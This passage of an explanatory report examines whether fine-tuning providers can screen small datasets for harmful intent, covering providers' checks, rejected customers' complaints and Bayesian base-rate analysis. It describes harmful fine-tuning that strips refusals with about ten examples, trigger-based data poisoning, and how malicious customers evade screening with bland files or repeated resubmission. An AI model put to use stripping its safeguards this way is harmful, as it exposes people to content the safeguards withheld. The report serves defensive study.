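# Can providers screen very small fine-tuning datasets for harmful intent?

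## What happens when a customer uploads a fine-tuning dataset?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a small set of examples so that it behaves more like them. A hospital might fine-tune a language model to write discharge letters in its house format, and a shop might fine-tune an image generator on photographs of its own handbags. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers some form of fine-tuning or had announced plans to.

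In a typical fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains its model on them, and the customer then sends prompts to the changed model over the internet. The provider usually keeps the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how a model responds. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement, in which the customer gets an address for prompts but no access to the weights. The provider therefore stores and runs a model whose behaviour a stranger has partly chosen. Before it does so, it has to decide whether the job is acceptable, sometimes from only ten short texts or twenty photographs.

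OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new job there, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Customers' existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Google's tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows customers how to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Microsoft offers tuning of both OpenAI's models and openly published ones such as Llama-3.3-70B.

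### From examples to a changed model

For a language model, each training example pairs a prompt with the response the customer wants. Microsoft's guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning* includes a complete sample file of ten examples, the minimum the service accepts. Each example has the same instruction, which describes a chatbot called Clippy as factual but sarcastic, followed by a general-knowledge question and an answer in that tone. For instance, when asked who painted the Mona Lisa, the chatbot replies that it was "some obscure artist named Leonardo da Vinci".

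Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives each of those responses a higher probability after the matching prompt. Qi and colleagues write the standard procedure as minimising the sum, over all examples, of −log p(response | prompt). An example adds about 4.6 to the sum if the model gives the wanted response a probability of 1 percent, but only 0.7 if the probability is 50 percent. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, customers should expect several epochs, or complete passes through the dataset, with a default number that depends on the size of the file. Training on Clippy's ten lines would therefore repeat the same ten answers several times.

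The sum has no term for other behavior the model should keep, such as refusing dangerous requests, so the training does not protect behavior that the examples leave out.

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the text prompt remains. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) made it practical to teach these models a single subject, such as one particular dog. The method gives three to five snapshots of the dog the same caption, which combines a rare made-up word with the word "dog". It then trains the model for about 1,000 steps, which takes around five minutes and uses each snapshot some 200 times or more. Afterwards the rare word works as the dog's name, and a prompt containing it can produce a picture of that dog in a bucket or on the Acropolis.

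Ruiz and colleagues found that a model trained on one dog for long enough starts to forget what other dogs look like. To preserve that knowledge, they used the original model to generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs and trained on those as well. They tested the method on subjects such as backpacks, sunglasses and cats. The same procedure with photographs of someone produces a person-specific image model, an image generator that can draw one identifiable person in any scene a prompt describes.

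### Adapters

Changing every weight in a large model and storing a full copy for each customer are both expensive. Most cheap fine-tuning avoids both by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *LoRA* (2021).

Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries, and ordinary fine-tuning may alter all of them. LoRA freezes this table, W, and learns two thin ones. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the tuned model uses W + BA wherever the original used W. The number 8 is the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated the change can be. An adapter has rank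 × (inputs + outputs) entries, a formula that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates with the same dimensions. This adapter therefore has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, or one for every 256 in W. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before.

Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple adjustment, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time. One adapter took 35 megabytes, while the full model took 350 gigabytes. A provider with 100 customers would therefore need about 354 gigabytes of storage for one shared model and 100 adapters, instead of 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

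Screening has to be cheap because providers charge so little to train on a small dataset. In 2023, Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than 20 US cents to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples. At a wage of $20 an hour, 20 cents buys 36 seconds of a human reviewer's time. Providers earn more later, when customers use their models, but the training fee alone doesn't cover a careful human review.

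### How small the datasets are

OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples, recommends starting with 50, and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* suggests starting with 100 and says quality matters far more than quantity. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making an image model of a specific person takes as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

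Microsoft also requires at least 10 examples but warns that so few will not noticeably influence the model's responses. That is wrong as a general statement, because ten examples were enough for Qi and colleagues to remove much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Several of the same researchers offer the likeliest explanation in the Stanford HAI brief, where they suggest that such training adds no new behaviour and only uncovers behaviour that earlier safety training had suppressed. Microsoft's advice may well hold for a customer who wants to teach the model a new skill, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a small file can do.

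### Four places to look

A provider can look for signs of harm in the dataset, the training run, the finished model and the model's later use. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) groups defences similarly, into dataset filtering, changes to the training algorithm and measures applied after training. The last group includes repairing the finished model and filtering the prompts sent to it.

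Data screening, meaning any check of the uploaded examples before training, comes first and takes the fewest resources. The provider can score each example with a moderation classifier, a model that rates a single text or image for prohibited content, or have a person or a language model read the file. Ten examples are easy to read in full, but they may reveal little about the customer's intent.

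The provider also controls the training run and can act there without knowing which customers are dangerous. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends freezing or restraining parts of the model where possible and mixing in examples of refusals. Mixing in refusals is close to what Ruiz and colleagues did with their ordinary dogs. It reduces the harm a job can do, but does not show whether the customer intended any.

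Once training ends, the provider can run a behavioural check, which tests the trained model's outputs before the customer may use it. OpenAI and Microsoft both do this. The 2026 lifecycle survey recommends running the same fixed set of safety test prompts after every change to an adapter, just as software engineers retest old features when they change a program. A single job can yield several models. OpenAI saves a usable version at the end of each of the last three epochs, so testing only the final one would leave two untested. According to *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), providers do not normally repeat the safety training after a customer's job, because it costs too much to do for every request and may make the model worse at the task the customer paid for.

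The provider's last chance to look for harmful intent is when the customer uses the fine-tuned model, and this chance lasts only while the provider runs the model. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish closed models, where every prompt passes through the developer's systems, from open ones, which users can download and run without oversight. Monitoring of a closed model can continue after the other checks end. For example, OpenAI will have no new training files to read after January 2027, but its customers' existing models will still be answering prompts.

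Checks at one stage do not reliably make up for gaps at another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested defences built for one stage of the process against attacks from another and found that they rarely worked.

### Content, effect and purpose

"Harmful" can describe the data's content, the effect of training on the model, or the customer's purpose. Any one of these can be harmful without the other two.

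A dataset can contain prohibited content and still have a harmless purpose. Google's *Image tuning* lists image moderation among the ordinary reasons to fine-tune, where a website trains a model to recognise inappropriate or harmful pictures so that it can remove them. The dataset for that job will contain the kind of pictures that a moderation classifier is meant to catch, even though the trained model only flags them.

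Fine-tuning can make a model harmful even when the data is clean and the customer means well. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school pupils and assumes the original model's safeguards will survive. The training data is harmless, but fine-tuning on it weakens the safeguards, and the chatbot begins to produce harmful material unrelated to school. The company is hypothetical, but Qi and colleagues measured the effect after training on several popular, harmless datasets, and Li and colleagues found it again in 2026. The lifecycle survey's explanation, also visible in the training formula, is that the procedure rewards doing the task but not staying safe.

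A customer can have a harmful purpose even when the dataset and the trained model are harmless in themselves. Suppose a fraudster fine-tunes a model on a bank's genuine letters to its customers. Every letter is polite and lawful, and the trained model refuses everything it refused before. The bank would have got practically the same model from the same file. The harm lies entirely in the fraudster's plan to send the model's letters to the bank's customers. Photographs of one person raise the same difficulty, since the customer may be the person in the pictures or someone who wishes them ill.

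Data screening directly checks a dataset's content, and a behavioural check directly tests its effect on the model. Neither measures the customer's purpose, so the provider has to infer it from the content, the effect, or what the customer later does with the model. This is easy when content, effect and purpose match, as when someone uploads many pages of abuse to get an abusive model.

### Three kinds of customer

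A provider that has found something wrong still needs to know what kind of customer it has. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes malicious fine-tuning, imperfect curation and deliberate contamination, which correspond, with a small adjustment, to three kinds of customer.

One customer means harm. This person knows roughly what the provider forbids and has every reason to make the file look ordinary.

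Other customers weaken the model's safeguards, or otherwise spoil its behaviour, by accident. The company with the school chatbot is one example. Bowen and colleagues describe another, a firm that wants a politically balanced model for editing news articles but collects articles that happen to lean one way. These customers mean no harm and would welcome a warning from the provider.

The third customer is honest, but somebody else has tampered with their file. Bowen and colleagues consider an attacker who plants text on the web for AI developers to collect, which is quite different from tampering with a customer's private upload. That tampering is more likely to happen at a supplier. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might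 infiltrate, though they add that few people have studied how feasible this is. In their experiments, success depended mainly on the number of tampered examples and hardly at all on their share of the file, so adding clean data gives a customer little protection. The attacker will often want the trained behaviour to appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, which can be a word, format or topic. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so the customer's own tests may well find nothing. Crude tampering is a small worry in a ten-line file, because the customer can read the whole thing in a minute, but the worry becomes serious if the altered lines can look as innocent as the rest.

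A provider would want to turn the malicious customer away, help the careless one repair the dataset, and tell the victim which lines to trace back to their source. But all three could upload the same file. If three of the fifty customer-service replies in a dataset are abusive, they could be an attack, a careless export of old chat logs, or a contractor's sabotage.

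## What do providers check today?

All three of those customers would go through the same checks. OpenAI and Microsoft each screen the uploaded file before training and test the model afterwards. In describing these checks, neither company mentions asking customers what the model is for.

### OpenAI's file screening

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it screened the training data with its Moderation API, which outside developers can also use, and a moderation system that ran on GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. OpenAI wanted to catch unsafe examples so that fine-tuning would preserve the original model's safety features. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a newer classifier for the API, which estimates the probability that text or images contain hate, violence, self-harm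 or other kinds of harmful content.

Customers whose files fail OpenAI's check get a standard message, which one customer posted on OpenAI's developer forum in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. The message lists two possible reasons but doesn't specify which one applied. Either the file has "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or it attempts to create model outputs that violate them. The first reason implies that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples. The second seems to concern what the file as a whole would teach, so a file could presumably be rejected even if no single line looks bad on its own.

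OpenAI's customer guide doesn't specify how many bad lines are too many, or whether the limit is a number of lines or a share of the file. The difference matters most for small datasets. One bad line in a file of ten is 10 percent, so a limit of 5 percent would reject the file, while a limit of five lines would accept it. In a large file, a percentage limit can allow too many bad lines. With a limit of 1 percent, a file of 10,000 lines could include 100 bad ones, ten times as many examples as Qi and colleagues needed to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

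### OpenAI's test of the trained model

One customer's log from February 2026, posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, shows that OpenAI validated the files within seven seconds, trained the model for 47 minutes and then immediately began evaluating it.

That evaluation covers 13 categories, which OpenAI lists in its guide. Two cover hate, two cover self-harm, and two cover sexual content, including one for content involving minors. Threatening harassment, violence, propaganda, and advice on illicit acts, such as how to shoplift, have one category each. The other three are "advice", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive", which OpenAI defines as little more than material that violates its policies.

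Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test prompts, so outsiders can't tell how bad a model must be to fail. Error messages that customers quote in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* include the test name "refusals_v3" and categories such as hate and illicit. OpenAI therefore probably sends the model requests it should refuse and counts how often it refuses.

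A customer whose model fails can add training data for the failed categories and try again. OpenAI suggests looking for ideas in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. This helps the company with the school chatbot, but a malicious customer gets the same feedback and can also try again.

After a fine-tuned model is released, OpenAI continuously runs automated safety evaluations on it and monitors how customers use it, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a more detailed procedure for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, emails a warning to organisations that repeatedly send high-risk ones, and cuts off their access if they continue, usually after seven days. But the supervised fine-tuning guide lists only models from the older GPT-4.1 family.

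### Microsoft's checks on Azure

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar pair of checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the most advanced models its customers could tune at the time. The Azure cloud service automatically screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm while importing it. The job fails if Azure finds any such content above a set severity level.

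Azure's rule is based on how severe an example is, while OpenAI's message refers to the number of bad examples. A single severe example among ten therefore appears to be enough to stop a job on Azure. At OpenAI, the same example might fall within the tolerated number, unless the job was stopped on the second ground.

After training, Azure simulates a conversation with the new model and scores its answers for the same four kinds of harm. Microsoft blocks deployment if the model produces harmful content above an acceptable rate. It then tells the customer which categories failed, doesn't charge for the training, and invites the customer to review the dataset and resubmit. Customers can't change the thresholds, even with a custom content filter.

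Microsoft's four categories cover less than OpenAI's 13. They have no counterpart to OpenAI's "illicit" category, so a model that had become willing to explain tax fraud would not obviously fail any of them. The description also leaves out the openly published models, such as Llama, that Microsoft now tunes. Microsoft still tests at least the OpenAI models. It tells customers in its current guide that if they pause a job, they can deploy the partly trained model only once its safety evaluations are complete.

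Microsoft runs these evaluations in a private workspace for each customer and keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. This protects customers that upload confidential text, such as hospitals and banks. But if a customer fails five times and passes on the sixth, the evaluations leave Microsoft almost nothing to review.

### Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers a tuning job from choosing a model to testing the result. Its instructions for creating the job include no safety screening of the data and no safety test that the model must pass. They include an optional evaluation that the customer sets up, and the sample code for it measures fluency.

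The safety measures Google describes elsewhere apply when somebody uses a model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that filters, some of them adjustable, block unsafe prompts and harmful outputs but do not directly influence the model's behaviour. Google also runs automated classifiers to detect abuse. If they find suspicious activity, Google Cloud may log the customer's prompts to investigate whether the customer broke its rules. This could catch a customer whose file would have passed any check, but only after the model is in use.

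Amazon sells fine-tuning of its Nova models through its Bedrock service, as AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) describes. Customers can also deploy customised versions, called Nova Forge models, on another Amazon service, SageMaker. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, classifiers look for harmful content in what users send to these models and what the models produce. The process is fully automated, and no human reviews or has access to either, so a borderline case can't go to a person who might recognise an innocent explanation.

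Thinking Machines Lab's service, Tinker, fits the two-check pattern least well. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as a set of basic commands for training openly published models. One command runs examples through the model and computes how the weights should change, and another samples the model's answers. Customers combine these commands in their own training programs, so they can send examples one batch at a time and try the model during training. As a result, there is no obvious point at which the provider holds the complete dataset or a finished model that no one has used.

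Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* give the company the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor customers' data and use of the service, by automated or manual review. It can also remove content and suspend accounts. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, forbids many uses, including fraud, malicious code and the impersonation of real people. Neither document describes a check that a file must pass before training or that a model must pass afterwards. The terms also let customers download some of the weights they have trained, after which the company can no longer see the prompts.

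Rules about content can be a poor guide to harmful purpose. Tinker's standard terms, for example, prohibit customers from uploading health information. The hospital would break this rule by uploading its discharge letters, while the fraudster's bank letters might contain nothing that the terms specifically prohibit.

Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines may well run checks that these documents don't describe. Companies have some reason not to disclose them, since a malicious customer could design a dataset to pass a published threshold, but outsiders can't assess checks they don't know about.

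### What rejected customers report

Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft have complained on public forums that the checks reject harmless files without a useful explanation. The most common complaint is that a file passes OpenAI's public moderation tool and then fails the fine-tuning check. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer had run every example through the tool, which flagged hardly any. Another customer, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the tool had flagged, and OpenAI still blocked the rest. The customer who started *Fine-tuning blocked* found nothing to remove even after lowering the tool's threshold to a probability of 0.001, and had already trained GPT-3.5 on the same file.

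A likely reason, based on the 2023 announcement, is that the public tool was only one of the two systems OpenAI used, so a clean result from it never guaranteed acceptance. Another customer in the thread got some flagged examples through, so a flag doesn't guarantee rejection either. OpenAI's support staff still recommended the tool for checking files in advance.

Several complaints involve politics. OpenAI blocked a file from an academic who wanted GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, then blocked the public benchmark of tweets from 2018 that the academic tried next. OpenAI's support staff suggested removing the problematic examples, but then the academic couldn't have compared the results with earlier ones. Someone else had the same problem with election campaign emails. In a separate thread, also called *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer cut a dataset from 120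 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it, and had to manually remove lines that mentioned politics.

Some of these may not have been classifier errors. The academic acknowledged that the data included crude language, and a file of hostile tweets may contain text that breaks OpenAI's policies. The purpose was still harmless, as with the website that trains a model to moderate images. A more accurate classifier would not help these customers if the rule applies regardless of the text's purpose.

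Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes similar trouble with Microsoft's Azure. Azure rejected a dataset that included film and television dialogue for violence, and rejected it again after Cohen filtered it with OpenAI's moderation API. The error message had a heading for the harmful lines but listed none.

Customers who can't see which lines caused a rejection have to find them by trial and error, and some have done this by splitting their files into pieces and submitting each one. Naming the lines would help honest customers and victims of tampering, but it would also show a malicious customer what to rewrite. One complaint in the long thread suggests that OpenAI used to name the lines and stopped.

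Customers have also complained about the test of the trained model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn requests for data analysis into step-by-step plans. The model passed OpenAI's test, but a later model trained on the same dataset failed it. Training involves some randomness, but the customer had kept the same seed, the number that controls it, and Microsoft tells its customers that a repeated seed should give the same result except in rare cases. A reply in the thread said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, so the fault was probably in OpenAI's system. In other cases the test crashed. The 47-minute job from February 2026 ended after three failed attempts at the evaluation, and its owner got no verdict on the model.

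These are individual reports, mostly from people annoyed enough to post, and nobody else can inspect their files. They are good evidence that the checks are hard to understand and that some customers with apparently harmless projects get stuck. But we can't use them to calculate a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless fine-tuning jobs that a check wrongly flags. Twenty wrongful rejections would be a rate of 20 percent if customers had submitted 100 harmless jobs, but 0.02 percent if they had submitted 100,000. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's description of its checks gives the false positive rate or the detection rate, which is the share of harmful jobs that a check flags.

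### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI says that on 2 July 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. This cut-off came after OpenAI barred newcomers in May 2026 and before the end of all new jobs in January 2027.

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on 6 January, the last possible day, will have about eight days to use the tuned model unless OpenAI provides dedicated capacity for longer, which it says may be possible in some cases.

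OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". In other words, a customer who once needed 50 examples to get sarcastic answers in a fixed format can now just ask for them. The quoted reasons don't include misuse or the difficulty of screening.

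Other companies still have to decide which files to accept. Microsoft has been expanding its service, and in April it announced that customers could train o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, from more than 13 Azure regions at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). It also offers a 50 percent discount on training jobs in a tier meant for developers, which leaves even less money per job for a careful review. Google still tunes Gemini for customers, and Amazon tunes Nova and, as Sawers notes, Anthropic's Claude. Tinker's customers can train openly published models and download some of the weights.

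## How much can ten examples reveal about a customer's purpose?

A provider can read every row of a ten-row file but still has to infer why the customer uploaded it. The file is evidence of a harmful purpose only to the extent that customers who mean harm are more likely than others to upload it. If website moderators are as likely as would-be harassers to upload files full of threats, the threats don't help the provider tell the two apart.

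Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs come from customers who mean harm. Before the provider opens a file, the odds that its owner means harm are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. After reading it, the provider should revise them like this:

odds after = odds before × P(file | harmful purpose) / P(file | harmless purpose)

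The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. The top is the probability that a customer who means harm would upload this kind of file, and the bottom is the probability that anyone else would, including careless customers and those whose data has been tampered with. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of harmful intent unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the odds start at 1 to 999, a ratio of 10 raises them only to about 1 to 100, so the customer is still about 99 percent likely to mean no harm.

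### Three ten-row files

A customer might upload a file in which every prompt asks for a text message and every response is a scam, such as a fake delivery notice that asks for card details. A model trained on it will probably write scams more readily, which is presumably what the customer wants. That customer could be a fraudster who plans to send the messages, or a bank's fraud-prevention team that wants thousands of varied scams to train a scam detector or run staff drills.

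Suppose that 5 percent of customers who mean harm upload a file like this, and only one in 10,000 other customers do. Among 100,000 jobs, 100 of them harmful, fraudsters would submit 5 such files and honest teams about 10. The owner of any one file would then be twice as likely to be honest as not, despite a likelihood ratio of 500. If only one in 100,000 honest customers had such a file, the ratio of fraudsters to honest owners would be about 5 to 1, and the owner would probably be a fraudster. These figures are invented, but a provider with real ones would face the same difficulty, because the answer depends on how many fraud-prevention teams use the service, which can't be learned from the ten rows.

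Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, faced a similar ambiguity. They classed a dataset containing insecure code for educational purposes as harmless, but accepted that it could count as harmful in some contexts, because somebody could use the resulting model to obtain code for exploiting software flaws.

Details in the rows can help. A working payment link in the scam messages would raise the ratio, since a fraud-prevention team has little use for one. The absence of a link would be much weaker evidence, because a fraudster who expects someone to read the file can leave it out.

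Now suppose the same scam messages are the prompts, mixed with some ordinary messages, and each response is either "scam" or "not scam". A model trained on this file learns to label scams instead of writing them. Most people who want that are trying to stop fraud. A fraudster could use such a model to see which messages look suspicious, so the file doesn't rule out a harmful purpose. But the likelihood ratio is probably well below 1. If one in 1,000 harmful customers and one in 200 harmless ones upload such a file, the ratio is 0.2, and the file should lower the provider's estimate of the chance that the customer is harmful.

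A moderation classifier that scores each message separately would give the scam messages the same scores in the fraudster's file and the bank's, even though the likelihood ratios in these examples are 500 and 0.2. OpenAI calibrated its newer moderation classifier to make the scores more accurate as probabilities, but even a perfectly calibrated score would be equally high for both copies because it describes only the message.

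A file of ordinary answers in a house style gives the provider the least to go on. Almost any business might upload one, and so might the fraudster with the bank's letters. The ratio is close to 1, so the provider's estimate stays near the 1-in-1,000 chance that applies to everyone. That risk is low because most customers are honest, and hardly at all because of what the file contains. A customer who means harm can also deliberately send a bland file. Stanford HAI's brief reports that 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag were enough to make models answer a broad range of harmful requests. A file with no flags is therefore weak evidence of a good purpose.

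### What changes when the file is small

A provider can read all of a ten-row file, whereas a reviewer would have to sample a file of 50,000 rows and could easily miss ten bad ones.

Ten rows may be too few to show a pattern. Suppose a firm exports ten random replies from its old chat logs and one is abusive. That reply could be a rare lapse or typical of the firm. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of abusive replies in the logs runs from 0.25 to 45 percent. With 50 abusive replies in 500, the interval narrows to between 7.5 and 13 percent, and the provider can be fairly sure that abuse is a regular problem. A longer file also tends to contain more signs of an ordinary business, such as product names, refund queries and misspelt questions from real customers.

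A file's size also affects how often a classifier flags it by mistake. Suppose the classifier has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each clean row, independently of the others. The probability of at least one flag in a clean file of n rows is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6 percent for 10 rows and 99.3 percent for 500. A provider that rejected every file with a flag would turn away nearly all honest customers who submitted 500 rows.

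A provider could instead limit the share of flagged rows, but this shifts the problem to small files. A clean 500-row file would have about five false flags, or 1 percent of its rows, and would almost never exceed a limit of 5 percent. A single flag would put a ten-row file over that limit, so 9.6 percent of clean ten-row files would fail. Requiring two flags would cut that to 0.4 percent, but a file with only one harmful row would then usually pass.

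Flags within one customer's file are not independent, because the rows usually share a subject, a language and a template. A pest-control company's ten answers may all explain how to kill rats. If the classifier mistakes one of them for a violent threat, it is likely to make the same mistake with the others.

As an extreme case, suppose the classifier wrongly flags every row from one clean customer in 100 and never flags the other 99. If their files are the same size, it still flags 1 percent of clean rows overall, but only 1 percent of clean files get any flags, whether they have 10 rows or 500. A clean ten-row file would then have every row flagged once in a hundred files, compared with once in a hundred billion billion if the errors were independent. A provider that counted the pest-control company's ten flags as separate pieces of evidence would be almost certain of its guilt, even though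 ten flags are no stronger evidence than one in this case.

The same caution applies to a reader who finds ten real scam messages. A fraudster or a fraud-prevention worker who uploads one scam as a desired response will probably upload more, so the second message adds a little evidence about the uploader's purpose and the tenth adds almost none.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Flags on whole jobs are also hard to interpret when few jobs are harmful. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the AI auditor that Egler and colleagues built to examine fine-tuning jobs achieved a detection rate of 56.2 percent at best. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were harmful, a check with those rates would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only about 5 percent of its 1,055 flags would be correct.

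Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by a flag's likelihood ratio, 56.2 / 1, gives odds of about 1 to 18.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all jobs that are harmful. If 1,000 of 100,000 jobs are harmful, the check catches 562 of them and wrongly flags 990 harmless ones, so about 36 percent of its flags are correct. In the researchers' own test, where most audits were of harmful jobs, nearly all the flags were correct.

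| Setting | Harmful jobs | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test by Egler and colleagues, 260 audits | 160 | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| 100,000 jobs, 1% harmful | 1,000 | 562 | 990 | 36% |
| 100,000 jobs, 0.1% harmful | 100 | 56 | 999 | 5% |

The base rates in the last two rows are assumptions. Egler and colleagues chose how many harmful and harmless jobs to test, so their mix doesn't show how common harmful jobs are in practice. The number of harmful jobs a provider has caught doesn't show this either, because it depends on how hard the provider looked. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) makes the same point about child-abuse hotlines, whose figures reflect how much companies detect and report rather than how much abuse there is.

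A provider could estimate its own base rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of jobs, flagged or not. The sample would have to be large, because if one job in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none. The investigators would also need a way to establish each customer's purpose, which for the scam-writing file means looking beyond the rows.

The 1 percent false positive rate is also uncertain. It comes from one wrongly flagged audit out of 100, and those were repeated audits of only five harmless models. Even if all 100 had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.4 percent. If 100 of every 100,000 jobs were harmful, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 69 percent to 1 percent as the false positive rate rose across that range. For even half its flags to be correct in that case, a provider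 would need a false positive rate of about 0.056 percent, or one in 1,800 harmless jobs, and 100 audits are too few to confirm a rate that low.

Because the check misses 44 of the 100 harmful jobs, a pass is only mildly reassuring. It lowers the odds of harm from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,300.

### A real case from child-abuse detection

OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse on 16 November, along with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it works and where it falls short. The card has a section on precision in live use. Precision is the share of flags that are right, shown in the last column of the table above. According to ROOST, which makes a free tool for reviewing flagged content, the card explains why precision can be very different on a test set and on real-world traffic. The drop from 99 to 5 percent in the table shows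 how this can happen without any change in the classifier.

OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48 percent fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) If 52 flags find about as many abusive images as 100 did before, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be right, which fits OpenAI's own summary of "about twice as likely". A company deciding how many reviewers to hire also needs the absolute rates, because the same relative gain could mean a rise from 5 to 10 percent or from 40 to 77 percent.

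Results from the companies that tried the classifier early are closer to what a reviewer would see. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The fal figure covers only high-confidence flags, and the invideo AI figure depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier's accuracy, so the two measure different things. Neither company could have worked out its own figure from the classifier's test results alone.

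An overall detection rate can also hide differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed 38.7 percent of the first group and 9.7 to 15.5 percent of the others. If abuse is equally common across the groups, an unflagged image tagged as Black is roughly 2.5 to 4 times as likely to be a missed case. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that organisations need this kind of information to set thresholds and decide when to bring in human reviewers. A single detection rate for all fine-tuning jobs could hide similar gaps, such as between English and Kashmiri datasets.

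A reviewer can confirm that ten messages are scams and still not know whether the customer is a fraudster or a bank trying to detect scams. Child-abuse images are easier to judge in this respect. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, so a reviewer who confirms what an image shows has settled most of the question.

### Evidence outside the file

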